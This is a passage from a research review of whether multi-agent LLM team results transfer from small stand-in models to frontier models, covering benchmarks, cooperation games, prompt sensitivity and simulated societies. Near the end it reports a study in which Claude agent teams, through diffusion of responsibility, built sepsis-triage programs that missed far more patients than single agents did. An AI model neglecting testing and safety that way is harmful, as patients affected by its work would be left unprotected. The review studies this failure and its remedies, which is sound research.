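| GPT-5-mini | 40% | +10 | −10 | +10 | +5 |
| GPT-5 | 65% | −5 | +5 | −10 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | +10 | +10 | +15 | +25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | −15 | −25 | −10 | −20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | −20 | −15 | −25 | −40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | −5 | −5 | −5 | −20 |

A researcher who used GPT-5-nano as a stand-in for GPT-5 to test whether a coordinator helps would see the number of solved tasks rise from 1 to 7. With GPT-5 itself, the number falls from 13 to 12. A difference of one task is too small to show that the coordinator hurts GPT-5. But a gain of six tasks, like the stand-in's, would have taken GPT-5 to 95%, well above the 80% upper limit of the confidence interval for its centralised team.

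A ceiling effect can shrink a gain to nothing, but it can't produce a loss. Claude Sonnet 4's teams did 15 to 40 points worse than one agent, so they must have failed at tasks that a single agent would have solved. A simple model includes both effects:

gain = h × (1 − b) − s × b

Here b is the single agent's success rate, h is the share of its failures that a team would fix, and s is the share of its successes that a team would turn into failures. Suppose h is 30% and s is 20% for both the stand-in and the target, but b is 10% for the stand-in and 80% for the target. Solely because b differs, teamwork raises the stand-in's success rate by 25 points and lowers the target's by 10.

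The break-even point in this model is h / (h + s), or 60% with these numbers. It depends on the task and the team structure, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold everywhere. A team that almost never spoils good work can still help at a baseline of 90%.

The repair and spoilage rates can also differ between models. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which a single agent does worse when its accuracy per step falls as its workload grows, and a team does worse when one agent's step needs information that another agent holds. If accuracy doesn't fall with workload, a single agent does at least as well as a team. A weak stand-in that becomes less accurate on long prompts could therefore benefit from dividing the work, while a target model without this weakness would only be hindered by the handovers.

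The stand-in doesn't always exaggerate, though. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 scored 30% alone and between 45% and 50% in every kind of team. GPT-5-nano scored 25% alone and between 20% and 30% in teams. A researcher with only the smaller model would have missed the benefit that GPT-5 seems to have gained from teams.

### Does the baseline matter more than the model?

Kim and colleagues report results for nine models (the eight in the main analysis and Gemini 3 Flash) on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which allows a rough comparison of how much each model gains from working in a team. The gain here is the average success rate of the four teams minus the single agent's success rate. Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain has a correlation of −0.74 with the single agent's success rate. A model's gain on one benchmark has a correlation of only 0.10 with its gain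 on the other. With nine models, the interval around that 0.10 is very wide (about −0.6 to 0.7), but these results provide no evidence that some models are inherently suited to teamwork.

Part of the first correlation arises automatically, because an unlucky single-agent run lowers the baseline and raises the apparent benefit of a team by the same amount. Estimating the baseline from one set of single-agent runs and calculating the gain from another would avoid this.

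Results from three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus support the same conclusion. All three scored 75 on the capability index that Kim and colleagues used. Alone, GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 36% and Gemini 3 Flash 34%. Their best teams solved 48%, 50% and 48%, gains of 3, 14 and 14 points. Two models with the same general score can therefore gain very different amounts from working in a team. Researchers can get warning of this by running each model alone on the actual task, but not from the general score.

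*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026) gives the most direct evidence, because it varies the baseline without changing the model. In October 2026, Vals AI, a benchmarking company, had OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications, both alone and as a lead agent with up to five helpers at once. Each model worked at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it thinks. The score is the average share of tests passed per application.

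| Model and effort | One agent | Team | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | 7.3 | 33% |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 | −4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | 3.4 | 33% |

Only the first gain is statistically significant (p = 0.005), so GPT 6 Sol at medium effort would have been a misleading stand-in for the same model at maximum effort. However, the difference between Sol's two gains is only borderline significant, and Vals AI ran each setup once. The gain for Opus at maximum effort removed as large a share of failures as the gain for Sol at medium effort, so the effect may be similar but harder to detect because there was little room for improvement.

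The same figures are evidence against a fixed threshold of 45%, because Sol gained from a team even though its baseline was 77.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because Vals AI gives partial credit for each application and its teams used more compute than its single agents.

The baseline alone doesn't determine how much a team helps, either. Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench have almost the same average baseline (34.9% and 34.4%), but the best team gained 28 points on the first and less than one on the second. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), small OpenAI and Google models handled airline, retail and telecom customer-service requests. Where the principle of Kim and colleagues predicted that teams would help, teams did worse than a single agent under a spending limit and at best matched it without one.

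In one of the study's comparisons, teams did worse under the limit in nine of the ten combinations of model and domain, by 11 to 36 points. A stand-in would mostly have predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but sometimes its loss would have had a different cause. In the retail domain, GPT-5-nano lost 23 points and GPT-5-mini lost 28. Conversations that ran out of budget account for 27% of GPT-5-nano's loss and 82% of GPT-5-mini's. A larger budget would probably remove much of GPT-5-mini's loss, but most of GPT-5-nano's comes from conversations that its teams finished and got wrong.

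The baseline on the task is thus a better guide than a model's name or general score, as long as the task stays the same. A researcher can measure the target's baseline with single-agent runs. If the stand-in succeeds 5% of the time and the target 65%, a team benefit in the stand-in is weak evidence about the target. Closing that gap by making the task easier for the stand-in works only under the conditions in the previous section.

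### Large gains on tasks that defeat a single agent

Strong models can still gain from working in teams if the tasks are hard enough. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on tasks chosen because one agent nearly always fails at them. The experiments used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games whose rules the player has to work out. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in parallel, with no assigned roles, and posted their findings in a shared directory.

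A single agent solved fewer than 1% of games. When five agents worked without communicating, at least one of them succeeded in 2.2% of cases. Teams of five that communicated succeeded in 8.0%, a rate that would have taken 33 independent agents to match. All of the gain in solved games came from four of the 25 games. In one of those, LP85, a single agent failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

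Sonnet 4.6 was no longer a frontier model by then. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the benchmark, and they wanted a model that didn't. This is a sensible way to avoid a ceiling effect, but it means the size of the gain can't transfer to Astra on the same games. The mechanism might transfer to tasks that are as hard for Astra as these games are for Sonnet 4.6.

The proposed mechanism is that agents can build on each other's confirmed progress. Suppose a task has m stages, and agent i would need time Xᵢⱼ for stage j. The times to completion are then

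independent agents: minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

communicating team: Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

Suppose one agent needs 1 hour for the first stage and 9 for the second, and another needs 8 and 2. Working independently, both finish after 10 hours. If they share each stage's result as soon as one of them has it, they finish after 3. This assumes that sharing takes no time, that every agent can tell when a stage is complete, and that the agents keep trying different approaches after they share. With only one stage, the two formulas are identical, so communication brings no advantage.

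The benefit did appear with other models on tasks that report a score along the way. In runs of up to 72 hours on packing shapes into a rectangle, the best Opus 4.6 team scored 0.922 against 0.893 for the best single agent, and the best Sonnet 4.6 team scored 0.910 against 0.891. A team of four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, compressed an image classifier to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160. Single agents already scored close to 0.9 on the packing task, so a high score doesn't rule out a team benefit when the score can keep rising. However, these comparisons use the best runs, and the long packing runs included only two teams of each model.

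On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't check partial progress reliably, the benefit of communication disappeared. One Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5% of tasks and a communicating pair solved 60.7%, but two agents working independently solved 62.4% when a task counted as solved if either succeeded. Park and colleagues treat this small comparison as descriptive.

Differences in compute budget explain some of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, whose teams had to split one agent's compute. When Park and colleagues imposed the same limit on two games where teams had outperformed a single agent, the teams fell behind. When each member had a full budget, the teams beat even a single agent with five times the usual budget. A stand-in experiment therefore has to use the target's budget rule, because changing that rule can reverse the result even when the model stays the same.

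### How stable is the ranking of structures?

On SWE-bench Verified, the four teams ranked similarly with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5. The centralised and decentralised teams beat the hybrid and independent ones with both models, but the single agent moved from last place to second. A researcher could therefore have used the stand-in to choose between teams, but not to decide whether to use a team instead of a single agent.

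The three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus fit this pattern. With each of them, the independent team was the worst of the four teams, and the best was either centralised or decentralised. But independent agents did worse than a single agent when the model was GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%), and slightly better when it was Gemini 3 Pro (40% against 36%) or Gemini 3 Flash (36% against 34%).

Rankings of team structures did not always carry over between models. On SWE-bench Verified, the independent team was the best for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the worst for Claude Sonnet 4. Kim and colleagues report that rankings agreed closely across benchmarks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is hard to reconcile with their own averages, in which each of the four team structures comes first on at least one benchmark. The independent team comes last on five of the six benchmarks, so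 the evidence for avoiding it is stronger than the evidence for choosing any particular structure.

The ranking is still more stable than the size of the gain, which ranged from +30 to −20 points for the centralised team on SWE-bench Verified alone. But close rankings should count as ties, because a small difference on one model can nearly vanish on another. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) compared agents working in parallel with agents working in sequence, on two open-weight models. When the agents were trained specialists, one arrangement was clearly better on Qwen, but the two performed almost equally on Llama. Replacing differently prompted agents with trained specialists had a larger effect and helped both models, by 12.1 and 7.9 points.

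The best team size is also unlikely to transfer. Kim and colleagues tested teams of one to nine agents with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

Evidence also conflicts on whether the coordinator or the workers should get the better model. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, presented at ICLR, 2026) conclude that the coordinator matters most. They built teams from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in which a coordinator could call a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. They compared these teams with a single Qwen3-32B agent that used the same tools itself. Both the coordinator and the single agent wrote out their reasoning before acting.

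| Test | Qwen3-8B, one agent | Qwen3-8B, team | Qwen3-32B, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step search) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The small team matched or came close to the larger model on most tests, but it was clearly ahead only in mathematics, by 6 problems out of 60. The coordinator never called a helper on these problems, so the lead can't come from teamwork and shouldn't be carried over as a finding about team structure. The likely cause is the team's structured memory, a compact record of earlier steps that the single agents didn't have. Without it, the team's score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%, the same as a single Qwen3-8B agent reasoning without tools.

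The claim about the coordinator also needs care. Letting the coordinator reason raised the GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0%, but using a larger model in that role didn't consistently improve the score. With reasoning on for all agents and 8-billion-parameter workers, the team scored 21.2% with a 32-billion-parameter coordinator and 24.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three closed model families, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers, by 2 to 5 points. Those margins are small for 100 tasks, and the two studies also used different tasks and harnesses. Nobody has run both arrangements on local and frontier models in the same harness. Until somebody does, a result about which role needs the better model shouldn't be assumed to transfer between them. The ICLR study also provides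 no direct evidence about frontier models, since both of its models are open-weight Qwens.

### Findings that depend on the task's structure

A finding has a better chance of transferring if it follows from the task and not from what the model can do. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested one candidate, Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a job can run on several processors:

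maximum speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of agents; the formula has no term for the model. With five agents, the limit is 3.6 if p is 90%, 1.7 if it is 50% and 1.2 if it is 20%.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents coding projects with 20 small tasks each, and varied how many of the tasks had to wait for earlier ones. They used three closed models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the harness assigned the tasks in advance, highly parallel projects sped up most and highly serial ones barely sped up, as Amdahl's law predicts. How close the teams came to the law's limit on speedup depended on the model. On highly parallel projects, GPT-5.2 and Gemini fell clearly short of it, while Claude did not.

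In a second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks. The median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36 when tasks were assigned, so a typical team was slower than a single agent. The agents also overwrote each other's files, and the median number of failed tests was 19 instead of 4. Both differences held for each of the three models. However, with every model, agents that chose their own tasks spent less time waiting for a slow teammate, because others could pick up unfinished work.

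These are good candidates for transfer because the direction was the same in models from three companies and dependencies between tasks mostly explain it. But no small or open-weight model was tested, and the speedups exclude runs that never finished. Even these strong models needed 91 repeat runs after self-organised teams ran out of time, 60 of them with GPT-5.2. The harness also counted a task as done when an agent said it was, so a weak stand-in that declared tasks finished too early could look very fast.

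The task's structure also matters less when the model decides how to divide the work. In the Vals AI experiment, both lead agents got the same short instruction. GPT 6 Sol split the application among parallel helpers within minutes, and at maximum effort its team took 28 minutes instead of 38. Claude Opus 5.5 usually planned how the parts should fit together before sending out helpers in successive waves, and its team took 174 minutes instead of 75. An experiment that tests the structure itself should therefore use the harness to impose it on both the stand-in and the target. The stand-in's choices are no substitute for observing how the target organises its own team.

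With a local stand-in, speed also needs to be measured in rounds until the work passes its tests rather than in elapsed time, because agents sharing one graphics card compete for it, whereas requests to a company's servers can run in parallel. This measure also shows when an agent has stopped too early.

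## Do findings about cooperation and social behaviour carry over?

The previous sections dealt mostly with competence, meaning what agents achieve when they try. An agent may be able to warn a teammate and still not do it, so this section is about conduct, meaning what agents do when they have several options. Examples include whether they share information and whether they take more than their share of a common resource.

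Social behaviour may transfer less reliably because it depends heavily on post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a text-predicting model to follow instructions, decline some requests and behave in a certain way. Developers use different data and have different aims at this stage. One may reward a model for keeping strictly to its assigned task, while another may reward it for pointing out problems outside that task. Two models with equal benchmark scores can therefore treat their teammates quite differently, and testing a single agent reveals little about this difference.

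### A game in which one agent pays to protect another

Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game separates willingness to help from the skills that helping requires. The name comes from the economics of teams, where one member's effort to benefit another is often worthwhile for the group but not for the person who makes it.

In the two-agent version, each agent has its own case, with one hidden unsafe option, and makes three decisions:

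- Querying: an agent either answers a question about its own case, which earns 0.35, or pays 0.10 to learn which option in its partner's case is unsafe.
- Warning: an agent that queried can post what it learned on a shared board.
- Use: each agent reads the board and picks an option in its own case. The best safe option earns 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both picks are right.

The unsafe option is normally the one with the highest visible value, so an agent that goes by value picks it unless somebody warns it. If agents pass on and use whatever they learn, the payoffs are:

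| | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query, but an agent that expects its partner not to query should not query either.

With a query cost of k, two agents that both query earn 0.65 − k each, which is more than the 0.35 they earn by working separately as long as k is below 0.30. But an agent that is sure of its partner's help earns 0.50 by not helping in return, so self-interest favours querying only while k is below 0.15.

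Malenfant ran the game with 14 open-weight models and four frontier models from mid-2026. The table shows some of the results at the standard cost of 0.10. "Passed on" is the share of opportunities in which an agent learned the fact and posted a correct warning.

| Model | Team success | Queried | Passed on | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (frontier) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
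| Claude Opus 4.8 (frontier) | 77.8% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (frontier) | 22.2% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (frontier) | 0.0% | 26.7% | 2.2% | 48.9% |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 27.3% | 59.0% | 52.7% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3% | 64.8% | 50.9% | 99.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 20.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.9% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 77.8% | 9.2% | 60.4% |
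| Random choices | 11.7% | 55.8% | 6.1% | 100% |

Model size doesn't predict success. OLMo3.1-32B succeeded in 27.3% of games, while Qwen3.6-27B, which is similar in size, succeeded in 0.9%. Eleven of the 14 open-weight models succeeded in 1.2% of games or fewer. That is worse than choosing at random, probably because agents that weren't warned were drawn to the most valuable option.

Willingness alone does not explain the contrast between OLMo and Qwen, because the harness could parse only about half of Qwen's replies. Malenfant tested whether format was the obstacle for two other models, OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, by allowing them much longer replies. The models then followed the format far more often, but their teams still never succeeded. Nobody has reported the same check for Qwen3.6-27B.

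Similar success rates can also have different causes. Qwen3-4B's success rate is within a point of Muse Spark 1.1's, but Qwen3-4B nearly always followed the reply format, while Muse broke it more than half the time. A clearer description of the format might therefore help Muse a great deal and Qwen3-4B hardly at all, so their similar scores alone don't show that Qwen3-4B is a good stand-in. Gemma-2-2B queried more often than Opus would need to for a respectable score, but it rarely managed to pass the facts on.

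A little training can change these results drastically. The imitation training mentioned in the first section raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9% to 64.7%, well above that of the untrained Muse Spark 1.1. The same kind of training raised Qwen3-0.6B's query rate from 0.4% to 74.5% but left its team success at 0.7%, and it made no difference to Qwen3.6-27B. A researcher could train some stand-ins to cooperate about as often as the target does, but that match would not be evidence that the two models respond alike when the incentives change.

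### Frontier models differ from one another

To measure the response to incentives, Malenfant replaced the partners with scripts and varied α, the share of the team's reward that goes to the agent under test. The scripts guarantee that the team succeeds if the agent queries and fails if it doesn't. The agent's own gain from querying is then

gain = α − 0.35 − k

where 0.35 is the reward it gives up and k is the query cost. A purely self-interested agent should switch to querying once its share exceeds 0.35 + k. At a cost of 0.10, for example, it should query if it gets more than 45% of the team's reward. Querying is good for the team at any share.

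Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs. GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013 in α. It went from never querying just below the switching point to always querying just above it. The errors of Nemotron-3 Ultra (0.024) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.030) were also small.

Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 had no switching point, because they queried most of the time under every condition. Muse queried 23 percentage points more often when its share was high, whereas Fable's rate changed by only 5. Fable queried in nearly all the decisions where doing so would reduce its reward, even though it correctly answered every question about which action would earn it more. Some of its explanations acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

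This makes Fable look like the most cooperative of the four, but in the full game its teams never succeeded. There it queried in 26.7% of cases at the standard cost, in 5.6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Sol and Opus, by contrast, kept querying at costs well above 0.15, where a self-interested player would stop, and gave up only around 0.30, where querying stops benefiting the pair. In the other version of the game, the partner is a script that reliably does its part, so Fable may help readily when it knows that helping will work. Malenfant's data can't confirm this, and trouble with the reply format also held Fable back in the full game.

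These four models were all at or near the frontier in the same season, yet their team success ranged from 0% to 100%. Frontier models therefore have no single level of cooperation that a stand-in could reproduce, so a stand-in that matches Sol is a poor one for Fable.

Two models that match on one measure can differ on another. In the scripted version of the game, Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, responded to its share of the reward almost as Sol did. A researcher who saw that result might have trusted Nemotron-3 Ultra as a stand-in for Sol in the full game, but its teams succeeded in only 20% of those games, while Sol's succeeded in all of them.

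### Rewording a persona can reverse the result

Models also differ in how they respond to details that experimenters consider irrelevant. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents. Each agent earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

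Every agent was told that it is strategic and wants to maximise its payoff. Only the layout of this persona varied, between a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list and a table. Moving from the paragraph to the list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 but by about 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model.

A fuller study by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly different figures. It reports the largest difference between any two versions, in percentage points of cooperation:

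| What changed in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game (neutral, moral or as a risk) | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

With 30 runs per condition, the small differences are uncertain, and Gemini's differences of 9.0 and 13.8 are not statistically significant. The large differences are not in doubt, such as GPT-5.2 cooperating in 98.2% of decisions with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. A researcher who tested the prompts on DeepSeek would have concluded that layout hardly matters, and could then have published a finding about GPT-5.2 that depended on whether the prompt used bullet points.

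A model's sensitivity to one detail does not predict its sensitivity to another. DeepSeek was not the steadier model in every respect, since its cooperation changed more than Claude Haiku's when the framing changed. In a second experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions chose whose posts to answer or share on a social network. The layout of the persona affected the share of contact between like-minded agents most in DeepSeek V4 Flash, where it shifted by 0.072, compared with 0.051 in GPT-5.2.

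The layout often had a larger effect on cooperation when a model played against a copy of itself. It changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against a copy, compared with an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude Haiku (by 46 points) and Gemini (by 29), but smaller for DeepSeek (by 9). Testing single agents against fixed strategies would therefore have understated the effect in three models and overstated it in DeepSeek.

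Some effects were more consistent across models. How often agents were active on the social network changed the clustering of like-minded agents in all four models, by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (complete separation). Perhaps this effect depends less on how a model interprets a prompt because changing activity alters the simulated world itself, unlike changing the layout of a persona. But the two papers report different results even for GPT-5.2. The earlier one found a significant effect of the number of posts in the feed but not of activity, while the later one found the reverse. The later study compared runs with matching random seeds and corrected for multiple comparisons, so its result is more reliable. Still, because the finding changed between two studies of the same model by the same team, it is a weak basis for predictions about another model.

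None of the four models is a frontier model in December 2026. Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS for finding out which details a result depends on.

### How much depends on the base model?

Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, tried to rank the design choices in a simulated society by their influence. They simulated a social network of 64 to 4,096 agents, which wrote and answered posts over 2,500 steps and regularly filled in a survey of their opinions. Across 595 runs, they randomly varied seven settings, including the number of agents, the shape of the network, whether like-minded agents started close together and whether agents could see their own survey answers.

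One setting was the base model, which could be Llama-3.1-8B, Minitaur-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-4B, all small open-weight models. In most runs the agents used versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on social-media posts, with 25 variants of each model to represent different kinds of user.

The study measures influence with η² (eta squared):

η² = variation between the averages for each option / total variation between runs

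η² for the base model would be 1 if all runs with the same model gave the same result and different models gave different results, and 0 if all models had the same average.

| Outcome | Most influential setting | Second |
|---|---|---|
| How easily a classifier recognises AI-written threads | Base model, 0.266 | Seeing own survey answers, 0.264 |
| Change in consensus | Base model, 0.090 | Seeing own survey answers, 0.028 |
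| How often agents change their opinion | Number of agents, 0.230 | Base model, 0.200 |
| Change in clustering of like-minded agents | Like-minded agents start close together, 0.088 | Number of agents, 0.037 |

The table gives only modest support to Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' conclusion that the base model matters most. The base model comes first for two of the four outcomes, and for one of those its lead is 0.002. For opinion changes it comes second to the number of agents, though the researchers suspect that the effect of the number of agents is an artefact of how they ran the surveys. Even for consensus, where the base model has a clear lead, it accounts for only 9% of the variation.

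η² also depends on which options a study compares. All four models here had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from these runs whether adding a frontier model would raise the base model's share of the variance considerably or hardly at all.

The details are more useful than the ranking for judging stand-ins. Consensus fell by 0.095 with Minitaur, 0.055 with Qwen and 0.027 with Llama, and rose by 0.025 with Gemma. Minitaur is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers trained further on data from psychology experiments, so the two share an architecture, a size and most of their training. The further training was still enough to make their results differ. However, the models also started from different levels of agreement, and consensus fell more when the starting level was higher. Some of the difference may therefore come from the starting levels rather than from how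 the agents argued.

Treatment effects also differed between models. When Qwen agents could see their own earlier survey answers, the loss of consensus fell from 0.107 to 0.004. With Minitaur, it was 0.095 whether or not agents could see their answers. So even among these four small models, one can't safely stand in for another to test the effect of this setting. By contrast, starting like-minded agents close together shifted clustering in the same direction with every model, and a biased news account had no measurable effect on any outcome.

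The fine-tuning had one of the largest effects. In 72 runs with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, agents changed their opinions about a quarter as often as in runs with the fine-tuned version (5.7% against 21.0%), largely because nearly all of them started with the same opinion, which left almost no disagreement to study.

### Which older findings survived a change of model?

Two studies reproduced well-known experiments and added new models. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment from GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024). Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

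The original study found that only the largest models kept the fishery going for all twelve months, and that weaker models lasted longer when the prompt included a "universalisation" sentence, which said that stocks would shrink if the total catch exceeded a stated amount. The table gives the average number of months survived in the reproduction. The last column is for a mathematically equivalent version in which flatmates have to remove rubbish from a shared house.

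| Model | Fishery | Fishery with added sentence | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |

All the models that Curvo and colleagues retested from the original study passed or failed as before, though with only three runs each. Of the new models, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4-turbo almost exactly, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. In this experiment, a large open-weight model was a better stand-in for GPT-4-turbo than a small closed model from GPT-4-turbo's own developer. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the match is not evidence about today's frontier models.

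Results with the added sentence show floor and ceiling effects in social behaviour. The sentence did not help Llama-2-13B, which still failed, or extend survival for the three best models, which never failed even without it. For the models in between, it extended survival by up to eleven months. GPT-4o's agents had been fishing too cautiously, and the sentence raised their average catch from 71 tons to 116, a benefit that a study measuring only survival would have missed.

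The sentence also states the sustainable catch, which the agents would otherwise have to calculate. Some of the weaker models may have overfished because they miscalculated it, not because they were greedy. If so, the sentence made up for a missing skill, like the shared coordinate system in the maze study, and should do little for a model that can do the calculation.

Of the eleven models that played both the fishery and the rubbish versions of the game, three always survived the fishery and eight always survived the rubbish version. Llama-3-8B would have been an excellent stand-in for GPT-4o in the rubbish version but useless in the fishery.

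DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo looked identical in groups of their own copies but differed in mixed groups. Four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all twelve months, while four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average. There were only a few runs of each, but the gap is large. Even if two models agree perfectly in uniform groups, they need to be compared again in mixed groups before one stands in for the other there.

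The second reproduction concerns games in which agents with different interests negotiate over a joint project. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, Garcia, Hajkova and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They confirmed the original findings. The larger open-weight models nearly matched the closed ones, but models below 10 billion parameters struggled to keep to the format and reply coherently.

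In many scenarios, a single agent looking for a deal without any negotiation did about as well as the group. This weakens the reassuring result, because a stand-in could match the target's score by reasoning similarly and still bargain very differently.

### Do failures of teamwork recur across models?

Two studies from autumn 2026 used much stronger models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, with about 30 runs per model in each condition.

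In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The team had a project manager and eight programmers. The safety gap is the difference between the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught and the share that a single agent's program caught.

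With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who had used the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 as a stand-in for Mythos Preview would have found no problem. (A small gap doesn't mean that a team is safe, since the single agent may do badly too.)

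The order reversed in the second task, in which the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A correction factor from one task would have been far off in the other, even within one developer's family of models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Together, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in a statistical analysis. In the recommender task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which they consistently accounted for part of the gap, so the mechanism transferred less well than the finding of a gap.

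The remedy transferred best. When the manager wrote a document with safety requirements for the whole system and also put one programmer in charge of safety, the sepsis teams returned to the level of a single agent with every model. In the recommender task, the same combination closed most of the gap for four models and about half of it for Opus 4.6. Individual measures were less dependable. A safety lead alone had uneven results in the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and a group chat helped somewhat, but only with the two most capable models. All this evidence comes from Claude models, so it is unknown whether the remedy works with a local model.

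*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests models from three developers. It compares one coordinator that serves every user with separate agents that each serve a different user and share a scarce resource. In one environment, patients with urgent problems call a clinic whose calendar is full. An agent succeeds if it gets its patient in before a deadline and finds a new appointment for the person it displaces. The patient's facts either arrive in one call or are spread over several.

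| Model | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
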